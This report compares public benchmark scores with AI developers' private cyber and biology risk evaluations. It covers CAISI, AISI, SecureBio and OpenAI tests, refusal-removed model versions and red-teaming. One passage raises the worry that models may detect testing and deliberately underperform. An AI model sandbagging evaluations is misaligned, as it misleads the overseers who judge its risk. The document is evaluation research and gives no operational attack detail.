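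AISI's tests partly support CAISI's estimate. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, on the simulated network. Both open-weight models therefore look further behind when they have to carry out a whole attack. AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it used few ranges. AISI also can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or persistence.

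CAISI took steps to avoid some problems with off-the-shelf scores. It ran both open-weight models on its own servers to avoid company filters, and gave all models equal budgets on the hacking puzzles. To check its set-up, it reproduced the developers' results on GPQA-Diamond. But it did not train away the models' remaining refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of the ten ExploitBench tasks on which CAISI counted refusals. A refusal rate measured on questions can therefore be a very poor guide to whether a model will carry out hacking tasks.

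The set-up can change scores a great deal. CAISI reported CyBench scores of 73.5% for GPT-5 and 46.9% for Claude Opus 4, while the top score in Concordia AI's first report, from about the same time, was 40%. The two organisations may have tested different models, but outsiders should not compare their CyBench scores with each other.

### How CAISI combines the tests

CAISI reduces each model's results to one number using item response theory, the method that Ellison and colleagues applied to biology questions. The method estimates task difficulty along with model ability, so a model that solves half of a hard set gets a higher number than one that solves half of an easy set.

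CAISI's version is simpler than the one described earlier, because it assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. If θ is a model's ability and δ a task's difficulty, the model's chance of success is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

The odds of success, p ÷ (1 − p), are then e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, which depends only on the difference in their abilities.

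CAISI reports ability on a scale where a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. In its May evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, and about a 61% chance of solving one that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time.

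The method can also fill in missing results. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 hacking puzzles and used the puzzles' difficulty to estimate its results on the rest. The 32% in the table is that estimate.

Using a single number to describe a model's ability means assuming that a more capable model has a better chance on every task. The November 2025 results don't fit that assumption well. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about four points higher than gpt-oss on MMLU-Pro but more than nine points lower on CyBench. On CVE-Bench, another cyber test, K2 Thinking was eight points ahead. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, but an average over different skills will hide any that are real.

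The choice of tests also affects the results. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, but cyber was only one of five equally weighted subjects, alongside mathematics, science, software and abstract reasoning. The separate cyber scale CAISI calculated for GLM-5.2 is much more useful for judging a cyber threshold. K3's position on that scale depends on the assumption that skill with flaws in one browser component reflects general hacking ability.

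### A network with no planted route

ExploitBench clearly separated the leading models from K3 in July 2026, but OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 100%. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, or GPT-6 Astra may have learned about the older ones from its training data. Either way, a task-based test can saturate as quickly as a question set, and public flaws can leak into training data as easily as public questions. ExploitBench can still be used to tell that a model like K3 is behind, just as WMDP can still be used to identify a very weak model.

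AISI had already built a harder test than The Last Ones, which no model had completed until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026. The harder test, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months on it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

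AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
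| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which suggests a true success rate above about 73% on this network. Besides applying known techniques, the models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before. A question set with fixed answers can't measure this kind of work.

Shorter tasks had given little indication of such a large difference. The security firm Irregular also compared the two models, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol on individual network-attack challenges, and 100% and 85% on finding and exploiting software flaws. An outsider with only those scores might have thought the models were close in ability.

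### Whether Zero Energy settles the "Critical" rating

"Critical" is the highest cyber threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, and a model can qualify in two ways. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems and turn them into working exploits without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a broad goal. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. By November, it had rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical.

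AISI concluded that its results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. The results are relevant to the second criterion, because the models attacked a whole network when given only a high-level goal. They provide little evidence on the first criterion, which concerns many real systems.

How strongly they support the rating depends on what counts as a hardened target. Zero Energy follows many standard defensive practices, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several ways it was easier than a real target. No security team was watching or responding. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, although this also left fewer ways in. A configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, like that of an attacker who already had a foothold but no passwords. Irregular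 found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

These findings are compatible if Zero Energy is somewhere between an ordinary network and a fully hardened one. The Critical rating is open to dispute, but the findings show that both models can break into a reasonably well-designed network when nobody is defending it.

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. That is the right condition for judging a capability threshold, but a member of the public would get much less help from the models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of test requests designed to get around these safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An open-weight model with the same abilities would have no lasting safeguards of this kind.

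### What success and failure can establish

A completed attack shows that a model can combine its knowledge in the right order, which no WMDP or CyberMetric score can show. K3 did this in its one success in The Last Ones. A completed attack also makes uplift easier to infer, because someone who uses a model to attack a network may only have to state a goal, while a novice in a laboratory has to understand the model's advice and carry it out by hand.

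Success on a hacking task is more informative than failure, because a model may fail for lack of time, tools or a good prompt. The reverse is true of WMDP, where a low score is more informative than a high one. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting, and that AISI's testing probably slightly underestimates open-weight models. K3's failure to achieve full code execution in 41 tasks is good evidence that it could not easily do so in July 2026, but it does not show what someone could get from the released parameters after months of work.

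Neither range has an active defender, which is their most important omission. A real security team might notice an intruder, cut off its access and repair the flaw it was using. On Irregular's separate measure of evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. On that evidence, the large gain in breaking into networks came with little if any gain in staying hidden. Neither AISI range can be used to test whether this matters, because being easy to detect has no consequences for an intruder there.

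Thesis9 reports that AISI plans to test other companies' models on Zero Energy and that the next version will separate getting into a network from moving around inside it. Until then, outsiders can't compare K3 with the Astra models on that range.

### Attacks that need no new exploits

Much of the harm from open-weight models may come from attacks far simpler than anything in ExploitBench. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The centre attributes the lower cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to closed ones. Attackers gained speed, scale and persistence from the tools, but no ability they could not already get elsewhere, and none of the weaknesses involved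 were new.

Under this kind of threat model, K3's failure on the hardest ExploitBench milestone is little reassurance, because the attackers don't need that skill. Its one completed run on a weakly defended network is more relevant. But a success rate on a single network doesn't measure how many organisations an attacker could target at once or what each attempt would cost.

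## How public scores compare with developers' private evaluations

Public benchmarks are useful substitutes only if they lead to roughly the same verdict as the developer's own evaluation. This can be checked for a few models that have both a published verdict from the developer and published scores on these benchmarks. Among OpenAI's models, the verdicts have become more severe as virology scores have risen. Across companies, scores and verdicts correspond much less closely, and some of the private evidence behind the verdicts is a public test in a different format.

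### What a developer can test that outsiders can't

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) sorts its biology evaluations into three groups. The first tests whether a model reaches the High threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful extra help with known biological threats. The second tests for the next threshold up, Critical, and the third is only informational.

Turner quotes the card's descriptions of several evaluations with no public equivalent. One is Bio-Probe, the set of unshared experimental results. Another internal test, EUREKA-Bench, has the model invent and program a new way to predict something in biology, such as a protein's stability. OpenAI measures how accurately the method predicts results the model hasn't seen, and grades its novelty separately.

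Sequitur Research tested how much of a laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself in simulation. The model had to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of the results, work that would take weeks in a real lab. It operated the instruments, handled samples and dealt with mistakes without further guidance. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, so it did not test the difficulty of gaining access to one. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying, so the exercise is hard to use in judging the model's risk.

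OpenAI also tried a new kind of red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to get dangerous material out of a model. It gave two leading pandemic scientists a version of the model without safeguards and told them to use short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker with no specialist knowledge might when looking for an idea. The scientists found that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. OpenAI did not publish the specifics because they could draw attention to dangerous ideas.

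A public question set could hardly measure a model's ability to devise new threats. It would need an answer key for ideas that nobody has published, and the key would itself be hazardous. GPT-6.2 Astra far outscores human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, yet the two scientists thought it was weak at devising new threats. An outsider with only the virology score could easily overestimate the model's ability to help with novel weapons.

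Question sets also can't replace trials with people. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes uplift trials on acquiring a bioweapon, long virology tasks and red-teaming by experts. It also includes LAB-Bench and sets of knowledge questions, which are much more like the tests outsiders run.

Long conversations can also reveal things that a score does not. When SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 for OpenAI, three of its scientists spent about 22 hours questioning the model. It usually held back practical detail but still offered high-level direction. The scientists thought this would limit how much it could help a novice, but that an experienced researcher might still learn where the obstacles lay. In one conversation, the model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched an unpublished study.

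Early access also lets testers influence the product. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its outer filters off, refused only 2.1% of requests in SecureBio's test on evading DNA screening. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported the change, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. A public test run after launch would have come too late to prompt this fix.

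### How far the two kinds of evidence overlap

Public tests make up part of most private evaluations. By Ho and Berg's count, automatically graded question sets made up 40% to 80% of the biological risk evaluations at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in mid-2025. The most common were the Virology Capabilities Test and parts of LAB-Bench and WMDP. Outsiders who run these tests are repeating some of the developers' own work.

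Those percentages are based on small counts and don't show how much weight each test carried. They also include question sets that outsiders can't see, such as the tacit knowledge test OpenAI used on o3.

The virology test comes closest to a shared standard. The major labs share the test through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, as quoted on *Biological weapons development*, a TakeoverBench page that tracks scores on the test.

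OpenAI's more recent suites still include tests related to the public ones. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for life-science research, lists eight biological and chemical evaluations, including an open-ended ProtocolQA and a virology troubleshooting test in which the model selects several answers. Four of the others have names that suggest a newer kind of work, such as predicting how a protein will function. If developers continue this shift, the public tests will cover a shrinking share of what developers measure.

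### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss and its rivals

Outsiders rarely learn how one company's model would do on another company's private tests. Ho and Berg gave the example of o4-mini. It was broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, but nobody could say how it would perform in Anthropic's trial on acquiring a bioweapon.

OpenAI provided an exception in August 2025, when it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports how that model and three open-weight rivals, DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, did on OpenAI's own evaluations. OpenAI also included Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek's R1, to estimate how much web browsing might add to such a model. For an upper comparison, it used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests.

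OpenAI tested three versions of gpt-oss: the released model, a version trained to stop refusing, and that second version after further training to do as well as possible in biology. The further training used several public question sets, including WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, so those sets were no longer a fair test of the third version.

There were four main biology tests:

- Biorisk Tacit Knowledge has multiple-choice questions on know-how that may require tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field.
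- Gryphon Free Response asks for long written answers covering five stages of making a biological threat. Another AI model grades them against detailed criteria.
- ProtocolQA is the LAB-Bench troubleshooting test in its open-ended version.
- TroubleshootingBench uses procedures that scientists with PhDs had carried out themselves and that are not available online. The scientists introduced an error into each one and described what would happen.

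SecureBio then ran four of its own tests, including the 101 text-only virology questions. The table compares the further-trained gpt-oss with the other models.

| Test | Expert baseline | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | 80% | One point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Gryphon Free Response | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
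| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 80th percentile of 12 specialists | Lower | Clearly higher |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | Varies by test | Similar | About 3–5 points above DeepSeek-R1-0528 with browsing |

The expert baselines measure different things. The 80% for tacit knowledge is the score of the answers experts chose most often, while the 54% for open-ended ProtocolQA is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Earlier reports give a human score of 79% on the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, which shows how much harder the test is without answer options.

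On one test, Gryphon Free Response, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the further-trained version beat the expert baseline.

### Where the tests ranked models differently

o3 scored higher than gpt-oss on three of OpenAI's four tests and about the same on SecureBio's. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High threshold, so neither set of results would have given an outsider reason to presume that gpt-oss was over it. If o3 had been over the threshold, SecureBio's results would have been evidence under the reference-model rule that gpt-oss was too, and OpenAI's would have been much weaker evidence.

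The open-weight rival that came closest to gpt-oss also varied across the private tests. Kimi K2 matched gpt-oss on tacit knowledge, DeepSeek-R1-0528 was close on ProtocolQA, and no rival matched gpt-oss on TroubleshootingBench. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since certain tests had margins of error several points wide. SecureBio's tests can't be used to determine the order because Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio completed its analysis.

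TroubleshootingBench may have separated the models because its procedures were not on the web. Models couldn't have read the correct versions during training, whereas they might have for ProtocolQA. But OpenAI commissioned the test, and its own model scored highest among the open-weight models, so an independent run would be more convincing.

OpenAI did not train its rivals' models further or give them the same tools, so it underestimated what someone could get out of them. OpenAI points out that most of the differences in set-up favoured gpt-oss, so a rival model that outscored it was probably more capable. That reasoning is sound for judging how much releasing gpt-oss would add to the danger from models people could already download. But an outsider who wants to know whether Kimi K2 itself has crossed a threshold should treat its scores as a minimum.

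A side experiment by OpenAI gives a reason to test models even when their developers say they removed dangerous material from the training data. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half and filtered out some hazardous text. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but had not undergone the same reduction. After anti-refusal training, both models did about equally well in biology. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their training data much more thoroughly and found that filtering had a large effect.

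### The hacking results

Every version of gpt-oss matched or trailed o3 on hacking puzzles from public competitions. Further training seemed to help slightly on the hardest puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error. OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, and no model completed any of them without hints.

Most failures came from general weaknesses. The models managed their time badly, misused tools, or abandoned promising approaches. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. That many attempts might be feasible for someone studying software in private, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

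Every model scored zero on the private simulated networks. This was good evidence that these models were far from the High threshold, but the test was too hard to rank them. Easier public puzzles were better for ranking, as the wide spread in CAISI's CyBench results showed a few months later, although old public tests can be too easy to separate models.

### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked outside reviewers to comment on the gpt-oss experiments before release. METR assessed whether the method could show that a malicious user might push the model over a threshold. It did not judge the overall risk or whether OpenAI should release the parameters. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to a confidential draft but kept its conclusions.

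METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, all of which had to be feasible within 14 working days. OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR counted eight, apparently because it considered one urgent recommendation only partly addressed.

One recommendation was to check ProtocolQA more thoroughly. An earlier version had overstated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. Outsiders would have had little chance of finding this error because OpenAI was using its own adaptation of the test.

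OpenAI's o3 beat the expert baseline on three of the company's four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. The model was close to the High threshold, but OpenAI put it below. METR inferred that ProtocolQA might be especially important to whether OpenAI would classify a model as High. An outsider who applied the expert-baseline rule to only the other three tests would have flagged o3.

If METR is right, a private verdict depended heavily on a version of ProtocolQA, a public test. Ho and Berg consider the test artificial because its errors are planted and a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. OpenAI blocked models with web access from sites where they could have found the answers. It defended ProtocolQA as a measure of error detection, which its other tests did not measure. TroubleshootingBench answers part of the objection, since nobody can look up its protocols, and o3 fell short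 of the experts on that test too.

METR also asked which results would make OpenAI classify a model as High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement based on test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had preregistered internal thresholds for biology, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can therefore see the classification and many of the scores, but not how OpenAI uses the scores to decide the classification.

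### Scores and verdicts side by side

The following table lists models that have both a score and some published judgement. All the scores except Claude Opus 4's are from the Virology Capabilities Test.

| Model | Score | Published judgement in biology |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 43.8% | Below High |
| Claude Opus 4 | Over 56% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, counting only the questions it answered | Threshold not ruled out |
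| GPT-5.5 | 52.0% | High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 54% | High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About 61% | High |
| Grok 4 Fast | 54.5%, text-only questions | No threshold determination, but "low risk" overall with safeguards |

The GPT-5.6 Sol score comes from SecureBio, and the verdict comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's determination for GPT-6.2 Astra, in which OpenAI also rates the model Critical in cybersecurity.

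OpenAI classified its three models with virology scores above 50% as High, and the one with a score below 50% as below High. These results aren't enough to place a cut-off between the scores, because newer models tend to have both higher scores and stricter verdicts. The same pattern could appear even if the virology score had little influence on OpenAI's decisions.

OpenAI switched to High when it launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, three months after o3. It did so while conceding that it had no definitive evidence the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The change therefore depended partly on how much doubt OpenAI was willing to accept. After taking this precaution for one model, it would have needed a strong argument to relax it for a more capable successor.

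Public scores don't consistently match risk classifications across companies. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 both outscored every virologist, yet Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level and OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High. The two companies may define their thresholds differently, require different amounts of evidence, or have seen different results in private. The virology scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

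A model's risk rating may also stay the same while scores on different tests move in opposite directions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test. But Mowshowitz reports that it did slightly worse on the tests OpenAI uses for the High threshold and made a small net gain on those for Critical. He doubts that it deserves a Critical rating in biology, though he isn't confident. He also worries that models may recognise when they are being tested and deliberately underperform. That could lower scores on both public and private tests.

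### Why the scores are not fully comparable

SecureBio's own results for a single model can differ by several points. Its chart puts four pre-release versions of GPT-6.2 Astra between about 59% and 62% on the virology test. That spread is about as large as the model's lead over GPT-6 Astra, so the lead might partly reflect which version SecureBio used.

GPT-5.5's scores on World-Class Biology differ more. SecureBio reported 53.2% in April 2026. Its later report on GPT-5.6 Sol gave that model 68%, about nine points more than GPT-5.5, which implies a score of around 59% for GPT-5.5. The April figure came from a pre-release version. Changes to the model, the questions, the grading or the software around the model could explain the gap. The test grew from 70 questions when OpenAI studied gpt-oss to 96 by April 2026.

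The rows of the table differ in other ways:

- GPT-5.5 had its reasoning set to "xhigh" and refused none of the questions.
- GPT-5.6 Sol's 54% is its score without Codex, OpenAI's software for running the model as an agent.
- GPT-6.2 Astra's score is refusal-corrected.
- Grok 4 Fast answered only the text-only questions, and xAI ran the test itself.

Grok's score of 54.5% needs the most caution. It is slightly higher than GPT-5.5's 52.0%, but with a margin of error of about 10 points, Grok could be well below or well above GPT-5.5's level even if the two sets of questions were equally hard. Claude Opus 4 is even harder to place because it refused many questions.

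These differences in set-up matter little when models' scores are far apart. No change described here would account for the 17-point gap between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra. But the differences matter a great deal when an outsider has to decide whether an undisclosed model scoring 49% is more like o3 or GPT-5.5.

### How xAI uses the public tests

xAI runs many of the same tests as outsiders and publishes the scores. xAI reports that Grok 4 Fast, with its safeguards removed, scored 85.2% on WMDP's biology questions, 77.5% on chemistry and 81.4% on computer security. It scored 39.0% on BioLP-Bench and solved 30% of the CyBench challenges.

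Under the expert-baseline rule, Grok 4 Fast would be a clear concern on WMDP and the virology questions. On BioLP-Bench, it was roughly level with experts. Its scores on the text-only virology questions and BioLP-Bench were also each about 14 points higher than gpt-oss-120b's in Meta's tests. Meta's set-up may have differed from xAI's, but that would not easily explain such a large gap.

xAI reached a reassuring conclusion anyway. It explains that a high score means a greater capability to enable weapons development, but not necessarily more risk. Its judgement of "low risk" rests on its safeguards, which include training the model to refuse, instructions placed ahead of each conversation, and filters for weapons-related requests. The dual-use scores have a smaller role. xAI uses them for its comparison with the larger Grok 4, and it gives no score at which it would delay a release or add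 protections.

Distinguishing capability from risk is reasonable for a model that xAI runs on its own computers, but it would not make an open-weight model with the same scores any less worrying.

xAI's more recent *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports assessments of weapons-related knowledge, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, conducted in accordance with the company's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. The Grok 4 Fast card, together with what METR and the Future of Life Institute found in that framework, suggests that public tests are central to how xAI measures danger but have a much less definite role in deciding how to respond.

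Grok 4.20 can run as several agents working together, but xAI tested it mainly as a single agent. If the agents are more capable as a team, those results understate what a user could get from the model.

xAI's approach has one real advantage for outsiders. Anyone can download the WMDP questions, run them on Grok and compare the result, though the safeguards on the public version may interfere. Nobody outside Anthropic can do the same with its trial on acquiring a bioweapon.

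### Private evaluations are no gold standard

Developers often publish too little about their private evaluations for anyone to tell how good they are, so a developer's verdict can't be assumed correct when judging the accuracy of a public test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard to address this, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

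STREAM assesses whether a report explains which threat each test is relevant to, how the test works, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, how the model and any human experts performed, and how the results led to a conclusion. It covers only reporting, so a badly designed test could still score well if the developer described it fully.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compares three reports from spring 2025, including those on o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the STREAM standard. The developers wrote all three before STREAM existed, so the comparison is better read as suggesting improvements than as identifying broken rules.

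McCaslin and colleagues describe several broader problems with developers' reports. Some developers report that a model beats the human average without explaining who the humans were. Others give results only for a model with its safeguards on. Developers also change published tests. OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA may well be better than the original, but readers can't interpret the score unless OpenAI documents what it changed.

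Applying a few of STREAM's questions to two documents discussed above gives a mixed picture:

| What STREAM asks for | *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* | Grok 4 Fast card |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | For some tests | Only for CyBench |
| Safeguards active during testing | Yes | Yes |
| Margins of error | Yes | No |
| Human scores for comparison | Yes, in biology | No |
| Results that would establish or rule out a dangerous capability | Partly | No |

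OpenAI gets "partly" in the last row because it used expert scores as indicators and explained that poor hacking results would show a model lacked essential skills, but it did not publish the combination of results that would lead it to rate a model High.

STREAM also asks developers to state in advance what evidence would change their conclusion, which would make the conclusion much easier to test. If OpenAI had published its biology thresholds before evaluating o3, readers could have checked whether o3's ProtocolQA score put it below High. For details too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest letting an independent body examine them and include a statement in the report.

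Developers' incentives are another reason for caution. Ho and Berg note that a developer may have reason to test or report too little, since finding danger brings extra safeguards and delay. They suggest that evaluations by independent bodies such as CAISI, AISI, SecureBio and RAND might deserve more trust.

Independent testers may not get a model before its release, and Ho and Berg point out that some past evaluations didn't name the models tested. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for only eight days. It received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the launch.

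When a public score conflicts with a developer's private conclusion, outsiders can't assume the score is wrong. The developer may have seen something important in a trial or red-teaming exercise, or it may have relied on a flawed test that nobody else could examine. Its conclusion deserves much more weight when the developer explains which results were decisive and lets an independent party check them.
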